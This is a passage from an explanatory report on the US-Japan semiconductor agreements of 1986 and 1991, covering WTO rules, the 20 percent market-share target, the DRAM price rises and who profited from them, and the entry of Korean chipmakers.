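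### The law in 2026

The ban in Article XI still applies under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over GATT's rules in 1995. It covers restrictions on exports and sales for export, so a cap on a country's total production, including what it sells at home, would be harder to challenge. However, the chip panel treated MITI's production forecasts as part of an export restriction.

The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards added a specific ban on voluntary export restraints and similar measures, including systems for monitoring export prices. The ban also applies to the country that asks for such restraints, because members may not "seek" them. Members also may not encourage companies to adopt equivalent private measures. But the agreement concerns protecting domestic industries from imports, and a government could argue that it does not cover a limit adopted for safety.

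The main way around these rules is the national-security exception in Article XXI. In 1988 the Europeans did not challenge Japan's licensing of chips for security purposes, only the use of the licenses to control prices. The exception lets a country do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including military supply and an "emergency in international relations." The United States maintains that each country may judge for itself whether those circumstances exist. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019, when one ruled in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that panels can check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum.

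The United States appealed the steel and aluminum rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because Washington was blocking new appointments. The appeals therefore left the rulings without legal force. China, Japan and the European Union have a separate arrangement for deciding appeals among themselves, so China could obtain a final ruling against a Japanese or Dutch restraint on chips even if the United States could block a ruling against its own.

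## The 20 percent market-share target

The United States imposed more than half of its 1987 tariffs on Japan because Japan was buying too few foreign chips. It based this complaint on a 20 percent market-share figure in a secret letter, which was so vague that the two governments never agreed on whether Japan had promised anything.

### Targets for results

With a market-share target, governments specify the sales they want but not how to achieve them, whereas a government that removes a trade barrier, such as a quota, accepts whatever sales follow. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati called such targets "voluntary import expansions," the counterpart of voluntary export restraints. Section 301 cases usually ended with the removal of a barrier, but Japan had few formal barriers left, so the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked for a sales target instead.

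A market share is a fraction:

foreign share = foreign sales ÷ (foreign sales + Japanese firms' sales)

A market-share target gives domestic firms a reason to sell less, because the foreign share rises when domestic sales fall. If buyers in Japan take 100 chips, 8.5 of them foreign, the foreign share can reach 20 percent either because foreign firms sell 11.5 more chips in place of Japanese ones, or because Japanese firms cut their sales from 91.5 to 34 while foreign sales stay the same. Nobody proposed a cut that large. Parsons cites one theoretical study in which such a target can raise prices and profits for both domestic and foreign firms, and another that predicts lower Japanese output and investment. Hitachi's investment in chips fell from ¥110 billion in 1990 to ¥60 billion in 1992, as the deadline for the target approached, but Japan's electronics industry was in a slump by then,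 which could explain the fall by itself.

### The secret letter

In the public text of the 1986 agreement, which GATT circulated, Japan promised to "impress upon" its chip producers and users the need to take up opportunities for foreign suppliers. It would set up an organization to help foreign firms sell, test the quality of their chips on request, and run seminars and exhibitions. The two governments expected improvement to be "gradual and steady" but gave no figure. Reagan's statement of 31 July mentioned only helping American firms to "compete fairly in the Japanese market" (Reagan Library, 1986).

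The 20 percent figure appeared in the side letter, which Irwin reprints. In the letter, Japan "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign-owned companies would hold at least "slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market within five years. Japan also "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization." According to the next sentence, the outcome depends on competitive factors and on the efforts of foreign sellers, Japanese buyers, and both governments.

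On the wording alone, Japan had the better case that it had not promised a 20 percent share. The letter recognized the American industry's expectation, which is different from promising to meet it. If the share had stayed at 12 percent, Japan could have blamed American salesmen without contradicting the letter. An American official could still argue that a government does not put a number and a deadline in a diplomatic letter, and call the result achievable, unless it means to bring it about. Japan also had to do something to raise sales, because it had promised to encourage Japanese users to buy more foreign chips.

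Americans also disagreed about what the 20 percent figure meant. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in March 1991, published as *Renewal of the United States-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (1991), Senator Max Baucus said that Japan had "committed to the goal" of 20 percent. Jerry Junkins, the head of Texas Instruments, spoke for the SIA and called the figure a "benchmark." Rod Canion of the computer maker Compaq, who wanted the figure in a new agreement, said it was not a guarantee.

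Prestowitz blamed the vagueness on American free-market principles. In his account, American negotiators could ask only for "significantly more" sales and had no answer when the Japanese asked how much more. Irwin corrects him on one point, noting that Yeutter explicitly asked for 20 percent when he met Watanabe in Tokyo on 28 May 1986. But many American officials did dislike import targets, and the administration had considered and rejected a broader one in 1985.

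Keeping the letter secret let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but its contents leaked. The Financial Times printed part of the letter before the talks ended, the Los Angeles Times reported an "understanding" on 20 percent within days of the deal, and the newsletter Inside U.S. Trade published the text in November 1988.

Official secrecy hurt the United States more than Japan. Japan did not want to be held to the 20 percent figure, so it lost little by denying that it had made a commitment. The United States had to accuse Japan of breaking a promise, and impose tariffs for it, without being able to show anyone the promise. USTR even withheld the letter containing the commitment from other American agencies, which became deeply suspicious when the figure became grounds for retaliation. *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, a Heritage Foundation paper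 (Johnson 1996), reports that as late as 1996 Japan refused to confirm that the letter existed.

### Counting the foreign share

The governments had also failed to say how they would measure the foreign share. In a law-journal study, *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, Bartl (1992) writes that each side used a formula that supported its own position. Before the 1991 renewal, Tech Monitor reported that Japan put the share at 19 percent, just below the 20 percent target, while the United States put it at 13 percent. Unlike the United States, Japan counted the chips that IBM shipped to its own Japanese subsidiary.

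The 1991 agreement set a common method for measuring the foreign share of the Japanese market. The American government would add up foreign firms' sales in Japan, and MITI would calculate the size of the whole market. MITI kept publishing a second figure, which included chips that American firms made in Japan for their own use and chips that Japanese firms made for sale under American brands. In early 1992 the foreign share was a little over 14 percent by the agreed method and 16.2 percent by MITI's second measure.

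These figures come from Irwin, Bartl and Johnson. Because the method changed, small differences between the earlier and later ones mean little.

| Period | Foreign share of the Japanese chip market |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1986 | 8.5 percent |
| Second half of 1986 | 8.6 percent |
| First quarter of 1987 | 9.0 percent |
| Third quarter of 1989 | 13.6 percent |
| First quarter of 1991 | 13.4 percent |
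| Fourth quarter of 1991 | 14.4 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2 percent |
| Mid-1993 | about 18 percent |
| Early 1996 | more than 29 percent |

The share rose by about six percentage points between mid-1986 and the end of 1991, and by about as much again in 1992 alone.

### How the share rose

MITI found it much harder to make firms buy foreign chips than to make them cut output. To cut output, it had to persuade about ten chipmakers. An Intel official told Bartl that more than half of Japan's chip consumption was outside the large companies, much of it at their subcontractors. Even inside the large companies, the chipmaking divisions initially kept American firms from selling directly to the divisions that used chips.

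MITI surveyed companies about their purchasing plans, which also reminded them that it was watching. By April 1992, 83 major users had given the ministry plans describing what chips they needed and how they bought them. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"* credits the result entirely to the "painful procurement efforts" of Japanese users. It describes a buyer at a large car company who said bitterly that he had to buy the chips because the government asked, even if he ended up throwing them into the sea. The article confuses the negotiators of 1986 with those of 1991, so it is better evidence of lasting resentment than of the chronology.

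By mid-1989 the five major Japanese electronics companies were buying 20 percent of their chips from foreign suppliers. MITI had reportedly offered almost exactly that before the agreement, and the SIA had rejected it. In 1991 American firms had 12 to 14 percent of the whole Japanese market, depending on the count. After five years and a round of tariffs, they had roughly the share that the SIA had expected from MITI's offer, though MITI might not have delivered that share without the pressure.

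American firms also had to change. Japanese customers complained that these firms delivered late, had too few engineers in Japan and had served American buyers first in the boom of 1987. American firms made few chips for televisions, stereos and other consumer electronics, which took 41 percent of the chips sold in Japan in 1989. Japan's electronics association argued that without sales to consumer electronics makers, American firms would need 40 percent of the computer and equipment sector to reach the target. Much of that sector's demand was for DRAMs, which most American firms no longer made.

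American firms opened 60 sales, design and testing centers in Japan and tried to win "design-ins," in which a supplier works with a customer early on to develop a chip for one product. The customer then depends on that supplier for as long as it makes the product, so the sales are more secure than one-off orders for standard chips. Johnson counts fewer than a dozen partnerships between American and Japanese chip companies in 1991 and more than three dozen in 1994.

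Hardly anyone expected the jump in foreign share in 1992, and Bartl thought the target looked out of reach that year. Irwin attributes the jump partly to the weak Japanese economy, presumably because Japanese chipmakers' sales suffered more than foreign firms' sales. But the Japanese government had blamed the same weak economy when the share stalled at 14.4 percent in late 1991. A slump can reduce foreign or Japanese firms' sales, so it explains little without figures on which buyers cut purchases from which suppliers.

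The deadline probably mattered as well. In March 1992 the SIA published a report, "Headed towards Crisis," and its chairman warned of "dire things" if the share did not reach 20 percent by the end of the year. The share passed 20 percent in the last quarter before the deadline and fell back within months. Buyers would have produced this pattern if they had placed orders early to satisfy MITI.

### Whether the target deserves the credit

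The SIA credited the target, as did Laura Tyson, an economist sympathetic to the industry who became President Clinton's chief economic adviser in 1993. Baucus told the Senate hearing that, according to the industry, the progress was "almost entirely due to the target." The industry had an interest in saying this because it was lobbying to renew the agreement. Tech Monitor's report that the Japanese privately agreed is stronger evidence because Japan opposed renewal, but the report did not name any of them.

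Critics called the target "export protectionism," meaning that it reserved sales abroad for a country's exporters, much as an import quota reserves sales at home for domestic producers. Irwin agrees, partly because the SIA never identified a current government barrier. Johnson adds that a low share does not prove a market is closed. Japanese firms had 33 percent of the microprocessor market outside North America but only 6 percent inside it, and few people would conclude that North America was closed to them.

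The share could also have risen without any change in how Japanese companies chose suppliers. The overall share is an average:

overall foreign share = sum over all products of (product's weight in the market × foreign share of that product)

Suppose microprocessors are 10 percent of the market, and foreign firms sell 60 percent of microprocessors and 5 percent of everything else. Their overall share is 10.5 percent. If microprocessors grow to 25 percent of the market, that share rises to almost 19 percent, even though foreign firms' share of each product is unchanged. Since Intel was strong in microprocessors, a shift like this could plausibly explain the actual rise in the foreign share.

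Flamm used sales data to test whether the foreign share had risen because demand shifted toward American specialties, and found that foreign firms had gained share in every type of chip. According to Parsons, Flamm attributed most of the increase to these gains rather than to a shift in demand. Irwin criticizes the target but accepts that the sales data give the demand explanation little support.

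Flamm's result shows that Japanese buyers changed their behavior, but not why. A cheaper dollar, better American service and the new partnerships could all have raised sales broadly. Johnson attributes most of the increase to the partnerships and thinks they would have happened anyway. But both agreements promoted joint product development, so the partnerships are hard to separate from the policy.

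The target probably brought purchases forward, especially in 1992. It cannot directly explain the rise to 29 percent, since no buyer had to buy that much to satisfy MITI. The later growth fits the SIA's prediction that market forces would take over once the share reached 20 percent, but it also fits the view that American chips would have sold well without a target.

### The agreements of 1991 and 1996

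Carla Hills, who became US Trade Representative in 1989, criticized the 20 percent figure as "managed trade" and said she wanted "process not results." Supporters of a target replied that Japan could claim indefinitely that its market was open unless someone measured sales. American computer makers, who mainly wanted to end the price floors, agreed to back the SIA on market access.

Japan did not want the 20 percent figure in the public text but accepted it in return for the removal of the remaining $165 million in sanctions. Baucus had wanted to keep the sanctions until Japan reached 20 percent. In the agreement of June 1991, Japan again recognized the American industry's expectation, which was now a foreign share of more than 20 percent by the end of 1992, and considered that it "can be realized." The two governments added that this was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor on the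 foreign market share." Hills nevertheless told reporters that the deal "reaffirms and clarifies Japan's commitments" on market access, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

The argument over the target continued after the foreign share reached 20 percent. A Texas Instruments spokesman said in 1993 that the industry would be happier with less government involvement, but the SIA quickly denied that it was giving up targets, and some in the industry wanted a higher one. When the share slipped to about 18 percent, Hills's successor, Mickey Kantor, asked for emergency talks. European chipmakers had already demanded a 5 percent target. The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Strategy Toward Trade With Japan That Will Work* criticized the Clinton administration for seeking numerical targets for cars, car parts, telecommunications and insurance. A MITI official said the American complaints were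 convincing Japan never to negotiate such an arrangement again.

As the 1991 agreement neared its end, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *The Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Arrangement* that the agreement had "completed its role" and needed no renewal. It expired on 31 July 1996. Two days later the governments reached a new agreement, which Clinton's *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Agreement* (1996) described as providing "transparency and monitoring." Industry associations would collect figures on market size and foreign shares and report them to governments, according to Semiconductor Digest. South Korea and the European Commission joined a wider version in 1999, and USTR's *Semiconductors* says Taiwan and China followed. The industry forum, the World Semiconductor Council (2026), held its thirtieth meeting in Geneva in June 2026, with delegations from all six participants.

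### Writing a numerical commitment

The 1986 negotiators set a five-year goal without yearly targets. Steady growth from 8.5 to 20 percent would have put the foreign share at about 10 percent in the first quarter of 1987. The actual share was 9.0 percent, only slightly lower, and the letter did not require steady growth. That figure became available only well after Washington had begun preparing sanctions. With yearly figures and an agreed date for publishing them, the two governments could at least have measured the shortfall the same way.

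The 20 percent target also covered something MITI could influence but not control. The foreign share depended on thousands of purchasing decisions, on what American firms had to sell and on the state of the Japanese economy. When MITI set production targets for the 256K DRAM, by contrast, it dealt with one product and a few firms whose output it could count. It is fairer to hold a government to a production target, though Japan's denials to GATT show that a government may still refuse to admit having set one.

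## Who gained and who paid when prices rose

While the two governments argued over market shares, memory chips became scarce and expensive. American computer makers and their customers paid more, and most of the extra money went to foreign chipmakers, especially Japanese ones. The computer makers then organized against the price floors and got the US government to drop them in 1991.

### Scarcity profit

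When a government restricts supply, buyers compete for fewer goods and the price rises. The firms still allowed to sell earn extra profit, which economists call quota rent.

*Political Economy of Quotas*, an article from the Cato Institute, gives a numerical example. Without restrictions, a country imports 8 units of a product at a price of 10. If a quota limits imports to q units, the foreign producers' profit is

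profit = 7.2q − 0.65q²

The prices in this table follow from the same model.

| Quota | Price | Foreign producers' profit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no restriction) | 10.00 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 10.80 | 19.8 |
| 5.5 | 11.00 | 19.9 |
| 4 | 11.60 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 12.00 | 15.8 |

With a quota of 6, the producers sell a quarter less but earn 24 percent more, because they get a higher price for every unit they still sell and the sales they give up had earned them the least. With a quota of 3, they sell so little that they earn slightly less than they did without a restriction.

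Whether chipmakers gain from cutting output depends on how strongly buyers react to the price. With Flamm's elasticity of 1.5, a 10 percent cut in world output reduces revenue by about 3 percent, and the firms gain only if their costs fall by more than the revenue they lose. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same cut raises the price by 23 percent and revenue by 11 percent. The lower elasticity is probably more realistic over a few months, because a computer maker with orders to fill cannot ship machines without memory.

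### The price rise of 1987 and 1988

The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, according to Irwin, an increase of 59 percent. Flamm (1993), in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, writes that memory prices had fallen for twenty years and that these were the first large, sustained increases in the industry's recorded history. If the price had fallen by even 20 percent a year, a 256K DRAM would have cost about $1.40 at the end of 1988.

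Some of the increase was due to the dollar's fall against the yen. A dollar bought about 160 yen at the end of 1986 and about 125 at the end of 1988, so the price in yen rose only about 24 percent.

The end of 1986 was also close to the bottom of the slump. Flamm compares several annual price series for the 256K chip, here with 1986 set at 100:

| Source | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
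| Dataquest | 164 | 100 | 102 | 132 |
| Integrated Circuit Engineering, a consulting firm | 159 | 100 | 107 | 171 |
| Flamm's sample of purchase contracts | 145 | 100 | 114 | 156 |

In the last two series, buyers paid 7 or 8 percent more in 1988 than in 1985 for a chip that should have become much cheaper to make.

Small buyers fared much worse than these averages suggest. Large customers bought about 70 percent of DRAMs under contract, authorized distributors sold 15 percent, and grey-market brokers and resellers sold the other 15 percent. Between early 1987 and early 1988, American contract prices for the 256K chip rose by 60 percent, while retail spot prices quadrupled. If all buyers had started from the same price and distributors' prices had risen as much as contract prices, the average price would have almost doubled.

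In *The Story Behind the High Price of DRAMs*, Garfinkel (1988) reports that the memory for a personal computer he was building cost $300, up from $50 a year earlier, while the motherboard cost $119. Digital Equipment raised its computer prices by an average of 3.5 percent and the price of its memory expansion systems by 35 percent. Hewlett-Packard delayed a portable computer because it could not get enough chips for both new and existing products. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* cites Flamm's estimate that expensive chips added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer.

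Joe Parkinson, the head of Micron, told Garfinkel that companies with long-term suppliers had seen no shortage. He had a reason to say this because he sold chips to such companies, but the supercomputer maker Convex also reported no trouble. Hewlett-Packard's delay suggests that being a large customer was not always enough to avoid delays.

### Demand or restraint?

Strong demand is a credible explanation for the higher prices. By July 1988 the computer industry had grown for 19 months in a row, and new programs needed far more memory than old ones. Chipmakers were also converting factories from the 256K to the 1M chip, and the new chip's yields were lower than expected. Parkinson mainly blamed the American firms' exit from DRAMs in 1985, which he said had cut supply by at least 20 percent.

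Irwin thinks prices rose mainly because of the surge in demand and MITI's production cuts, which by 1988 had affected investment in new capacity. Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, puts more weight on policy, arguing that the price floor forced firms to reduce capacity, raised world prices and turned the market into a cartel.

The size of MITI's cuts does not show how much they raised prices, because the effect depends on the elasticity of demand. If Japanese firms met the ministry's target for the second quarter of 1987, they would have raised the price by about 16 percent with an elasticity of 1.5, but by about 56 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. The second figure is almost the whole increase in American contract prices by early 1988. The cuts cannot directly explain the high prices at the end of 1988, because MITI had relaxed them by then. Any later effect must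 have come from firms' earlier decisions not to build factories, and the evidence that MITI discouraged that investment is mixed.

EPROMs were under the same kind of price floor as DRAMs, but their price did not jump. According to Irwin, Japanese firms had less power to raise EPROM prices because Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor had never stopped making the chips, which left Japanese firms with a much smaller share of the market. The comparison is good evidence that the price floors alone did not cause the DRAM shortage. It is weaker evidence of collusion, because demand for the two products may have grown at different rates and EPROM makers were not going through the same difficult change of generation.

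Strong demand should raise the price of an easily shipped chip everywhere, so a lasting price gap between countries suggests that somebody is preventing resale. MITI had the means to prevent it. Flamm reports that the ministry made foreign buyers of Japanese chips register, required a certificate from the original manufacturer for every export sale, and gave firms informal guidance on how to divide their exports among regions.

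The clearest price gap was between Japan and everywhere else. Irwin notes that long-term supply prices in Japan hardly changed while the American price rose, and the Japanese business press reported a large difference between home and export prices in 1988. Japanese electronics firms faced the same worldwide boom, so demand alone does not explain why the chips they bought stayed cheap.

The evidence of a price gap between the United States and Europe is less reliable. Dataquest reported that European buyers paid far more than Americans for 256K DRAMs from mid-1988, but Flamm found a difference of only about 2 percent when he examined 85 actual contracts. His estimate is rough because only six of those contracts were with American buyers. For the older 64K chip, he found that European prices went from almost 20 percent below American prices before the agreement to almost 20 percent above them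 by early 1989.

According to Hart's review in Issues in Science and Technology, Flamm's later book documents wide gaps in spot prices between North America, Western Europe and Asia, and attributes them to reduced Japanese investment. Low investment would explain high prices, but not the regional gaps, unless something also stopped traders from moving chips between regions. MITI's export controls are the more direct explanation.

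### Did Japanese producers collude?

From 1989, MITI intervened less in the DRAM market, yet American prices stayed well above the estimated price floors, so the floors were no longer holding prices up. One possible reason prices stayed high is that Japanese firms had learned to limit competition among themselves without an explicit agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

Krishna (1985), in *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices*, showed how a trade restriction can help competing firms raise prices. When a domestic firm raises its price, it normally loses sales to its foreign rival. An export restraint limits how many more customers the rival can supply, so the domestic firm can raise its price with less risk, and the foreign firm can then charge more too. Both may earn higher profits, and the domestic firm may even produce less than before. In Krishna's model, the foreign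 firm prefers a voluntary restraint to a tariff that reduces imports equally, even if it gets the tariff revenue back.

Japan's chipmakers had also reported their costs to MITI and received its output forecasts for two years, which made it easier for each to predict what the others would do. Irwin quotes Flamm as observing that before 1986 Japanese producers seem to have coordinated successfully only after officials had responded to trade friction. The agreement may have given them the practice they needed to keep coordinating without the government's help.

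In Flamm's index for American customers, the price of the 256K chip rose by 40 percent between early 1988 and early 1989, while the price of the newer 1M chip stayed level. This pattern is consistent with collusion. In *Collusion Along the Learning Curve*, a study of a later DRAM cartel, Asmat (2016) argues that collusion is harder to sustain on a new chip, because a firm that breaks ranks and produces more also lowers its future costs. Collusion would therefore raise the older chip's price more. But there is a simpler explanation: firms were moving their factories from the 256K to the 1M, which would have produced the same pattern without any collusion.

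American buyers complained that Japanese producers were refusing them chips, and some hinted that the motive was revenge. Irwin thinks it more likely that the producers served long-standing customers first and avoided selling "too much" in the United States. They could have done this without conspiring, since each firm had its own reasons to favor loyal customers and avoid another dumping case. The evidence that MITI restrained output is much stronger than the evidence that the firms continued to do so on their own.

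### Adding up the gains and losses

Market analysts whom Flamm cited in 1989 estimated that Japanese producers made a $1.2 billion profit on 1M DRAMs in 1988. Irwin calls the gain from higher export prices an enormous windfall. However, the $1.2 billion is the total profit on the chip, and the firms would have earned some of it without the agreement, especially in a boom. Even a steady price made the 1M very profitable, because its production cost was falling.

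The best-known estimate of the effect on the United States comes from Hufbauer and Elliott, in *Measuring the Costs of Protection in the United States*. Irwin reports their figures and describes them as back-of-the-envelope calculations:

| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| American chip buyers | Loss of $1.2 billion |
| Foreign chipmakers | Gain of $835 million |
| American chipmakers | Gain of $260 million |

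The economist Jim Whitney, in a handout for a college course, lists semiconductor figures that match these and show roughly how the calculation works. He lists the affected imports at $4,185 million and treats the restraint as equivalent to a 25 percent tariff. Without the restraint, the same chips would have cost $4,185 million ÷ 1.25, or about $3,348 million. The difference, about $837 million, is the foreign producers' scarcity profit.

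Buyers also lost the benefit of the chips they no longer bought. In the handout, imports fall by 25 percent, so without the restraint they would have been worth about $4,464 million at the lower price. Buyers therefore went without $1,116 million of chips. Some of these were worth barely more to the buyer than the old price, and others almost 25 percent more. The usual method takes the midpoint, 12.5 percent, which gives a loss of about $140 million that was no one else's gain. Adding this to the foreign producers' gain gives a net American loss close to the $974 million in the handout.

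These results depend heavily on the assumed price effect. If the agreement raised prices by 12.5 percent instead of 25, the foreign producers' gain on the same imports would be about $465 million. The demand boom makes it hard to say which percentage is closer to the true effect.

How the losses were distributed depends less on that assumption. About 86 percent of the net American loss went to foreign chipmakers. Hufbauer and Elliott put the foreign producers' share at perhaps 70 percent for all American import protection in 1990. The share was higher under the chip agreement because it raised no tariff revenue and few American firms still made the main product it covered.

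Hufbauer and Elliott estimated that the agreement raised chip employment by about 2,300 jobs, which works out to roughly $526,000 in costs to buyers per job. The economist Arthur Denzau calculated in 1988 that computer manufacturing lost one job for every job the agreement preserved in DRAMs. Japanese computer makers could still buy cheaper chips at home, and Baldwin concludes that the price floor harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones.

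### The American chipmakers

Only two American firms, Micron and Texas Instruments, were still selling DRAMs on the open market, and both did very well. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and in 1989 it earned $106 million on sales of $446 million, a margin of almost 24 percent. DRAMs accounted for as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, although the company had been reluctant to press for aggressive action against Japan. Investors expected the benefits to spread beyond these two firms. A study that Irwin cites found unusually large rises in American chipmakers' shares on several days of important news about the dispute in 1986 and 1987.

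The firms that had stopped making DRAMs did not resume, even at 1988 prices. According to Garfinkel, they were afraid of losing money again. That fear was reasonable, because a new factory would take years to build and the shortage might end before it opened. Motorola instead agreed to buy unpackaged memory chips from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and sell them in the United States, an arrangement that kept the chips outside the price floors.

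In June 1989 seven companies frustrated by the shortage started a joint project called U.S. Memories. AMD, Intel, LSI Logic, National Semiconductor, Hewlett-Packard and Digital each contributed $50,000 in startup money, and IBM supported the project. A company that owned 5 percent of the venture would have had to buy 2.5 percent of its chips, so the owners together would have guaranteed a market for half its output. The project collapsed in January 1990 after it failed to raise enough money and large buyers such as Apple and Sun Microsystems would not commit to future purchases. DRAM prices were falling sharply by then, which made a guaranteed American supply less attractive just when the venture needed customers.

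Staying out of DRAMs was probably the right decision for most of the firms. Growth in the memory market slowed from almost 15 percent a year in 1984–88 to about 7 percent in 1988–92, while sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 percent a year. Those chips were also more profitable and harder for a rival to copy. Intel prospered in microprocessors, but it had moved into them because of Japanese competition in DRAMs, and the price floors did not cover them. Higher prices helped Korean firms enter the memory market.

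### The computer makers' campaign

Chip buyers had objected to the first price floors in 1986, but for more than two years they had no effective organization to represent them. The American Electronics Association was too broad, and its members included chipmakers. In July 1988 the computer maker Tandem told the association's board that there was an "urgent need" to change the agreement, but the board essentially ignored it. The Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association had Japanese members, which made it an awkward representative for American firms in a dispute with Japan.

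In early 1989, after the price of memory had soared, the heads of IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard founded the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP). They modeled it on the Semiconductor Industry Association, with chief executives directly involved and only a small staff. Other computer makers, including Apple, Compaq and Sun, joined for a $50,000 entry fee. In their invitation, the founders named the semiconductor agreement as the group's first project.

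The CSPP soon opposed the SIA in public. The SIA wanted the government to name Japan a priority country under a new provision of the 1988 trade law, because foreign chip sales in Japan were still short of the target. The CSPP called this "unnecessary and unwise" and said that it did not want the agreement extended. Until then USTR had heard mainly from the chipmakers. The computer makers were their customers and the larger industry, and USTR told the two sides to settle the matter between themselves.

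US chipmakers and computer makers announced a compromise in October 1990. They called the antidumping rules a "success" and proposed that the Commerce Department stop setting price floors for DRAMs and EPROMs. The chipmakers kept a fast procedure for new dumping complaints, and the computer makers backed the target of a 20 percent foreign share of Japan's chip market, with an extra year to reach it. The June 1991 agreement largely followed this proposal.

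The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) gave up less than it seemed to. Most of its members no longer made DRAMs, and American prices had been above the price floors anyway. The market-share target could help all its members, and it cost American computer makers nothing as long as any sanctions spared the goods they bought.

Andrew Dick, commenting on Irwin's study, argues that the chip industry never won a level of protection it could sustain politically. That is true of the price floors, but buyers could not end them before the original agreement expired, even after the high prices of 1988. The buyers' campaign against the floors eventually succeeded because a few large companies bore much of the cost, knew what had caused at least part of it, and had as much access to Washington as the chipmakers did. Small computer assemblers and retail customers, who had paid the steepest increases,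 had no comparable lobby.

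## Korean entry and the limits of restraining one country

American computer makers could not get enough memory chips from Japan in 1988, but they could buy more from South Korea. The 1986 agreement restrained only chipmakers in Japan, so those elsewhere could sell as much as they liked at the higher prices. The Korean companies Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar took this opportunity, and by the late 1990s Korea had overtaken Japan in DRAMs. The agreement helped them, but Samsung and Hyundai had entered the memory business three years before it, and Korea took the lead only after the price floors had ended.

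### Producers outside a restraint

When a government holds back one group of producers, the price rises and producers outside the group gain twice, by selling more and by getting more for each chip. Their extra sales also undo part of the restriction. For small changes, the effect is roughly

price rise = s × c ÷ (e + (1 − s) × h)

where s is the restrained firms' share of world output, c is the fraction by which they cut it, and e is the price elasticity of demand. The outsiders' response is h, the percentage by which they raise output when the price goes up by 1 percent.

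Suppose the restrained firms make 75 percent of the world's chips, about Japan's share of DRAMs in 1986, and cut their output by 20 percent. With e at 1.5, the results are:

| Outsiders' response (h) | Price rise | Rise in outsiders' output | Part of the cut that outsiders replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 percent | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| 6 | 5 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |

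In the last row, the outsiders' revenue rises by more than a third, while the restrained firms' revenue falls by 16 percent.

A new chip factory takes years to build, so h is small at first and grows with time. A restraint on one country can therefore work well in its first year but poorly by its fifth. Outsiders that already have a factory benefit first. They also learn to make chips more cheaply as they produce more, which makes them harder to displace once the restraint ends.

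### The Korean firms before the agreement

In the early 1980s Korea mostly assembled chips for foreign companies. *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Kim, 1997) draws heavily on company histories and interviews at the firms. It dates the change to February 1983, when Samsung's head, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. DRAMs had a large market and fairly simple designs, and the rise of the Japanese firms had convinced Samsung that a latecomer could catch up. Samsung also wanted its own supply because the chips it bought from Japan for its electronics often arrived late.

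Samsung licensed the technology for its 64K and 256K DRAMs from Micron, which filed the first dumping petition against Japan in 1985. A Samsung subsidiary in Silicon Valley developed products and passed them to Korea for mass production. By 1985 Samsung could design a 1M chip itself. This table compares Kim's account of Samsung's progress with Irwin's dates for the first appearance of each DRAM generation.

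| DRAM generation | First appearance | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1979 | Developed in November 1983, exported from autumn 1984 |
| 256K | 1982 | Developed at the end of 1984 |
| 1M | 1985 | Developed in 1985, mass production from 1987 |
| 4M | 1989 | Developed in February 1988, mass production by the end of 1989 |
| 16M | 1991 | Developed in 1990 |

The development dates make Samsung look more advanced than it was, since a company can make a working sample long before it can mass-produce the chip. Even so, the gap between the industry's first chips and Samsung's mass production shrank from about five years for the 64K to two for the 1M and less than one for the 4M.

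Samsung's first DRAMs reached the market just as prices collapsed. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later. Samsung invested three times its chip sales in 1984 and 1985, and by the end of 1986 it had lost about $250 million on chips.

Samsung's chip business survived because it belonged to a chaebol, one of the family-controlled conglomerates that dominate Korean industry. The group's telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses paid for the losses, and the chip business kept developing new chips and building capacity. Most American DRAM makers had no such support and left the market in the same slump.

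Hyundai, a maker of cars and ships, had even less experience. It founded an electronics company in 1983 and first tried static memory chips, hoping to avoid direct competition with Japan, but its designs were faulty. In 1985 it switched to DRAMs and bought designs from Vitelic, a small American company. Fewer than 30 percent of the resulting 256K chips worked. In 1986 Hyundai began making 256K DRAMs for Texas Instruments, and it did better because the work taught it how to run the process. Its chip sales that year were still only a tenth of its investment.

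Samsung and Hyundai had bought their technology, built factories and lost a great deal of money before the agreement could affect prices, so the agreement cannot explain why they entered the market.

### What the shortage did for them

There is a much stronger case that the agreement rescued the Korean firms. Kim attributes the 1987 shortage to MITI's production cuts and rising American demand for computers, and calls it a "window of opportunity" for those firms. Samsung's finances had become precarious, but from late 1987 it recovered five years of investment within about a year. Hyundai made its first profit on chips in 1988.

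In 1988 Korean firms made about 70 percent of their chip exports under contract for other companies, which sold the chips under their own names. Many of these buyers were American chip companies, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments. The contracts gave American companies some memory chips to sell without the risk of building a DRAM factory. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary faced MITI's output cuts while Hyundai made chips for Texas Instruments in Korea. According to Semiconductor Digest, the Korean firms moved to selling under their own brands in the 1990s.

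Goldstar is the clearest example of a firm that the high prices drew in. It had concentrated on logic chips and simple microprocessors, with memory as a sideline. In 1989, after seeing Samsung's success in the previous two years, it decided to enter the DRAM market. It licensed the technology from Hitachi, one of the firms that MITI had been restraining, since a firm whose output is limited can still sell its technology to an outsider.

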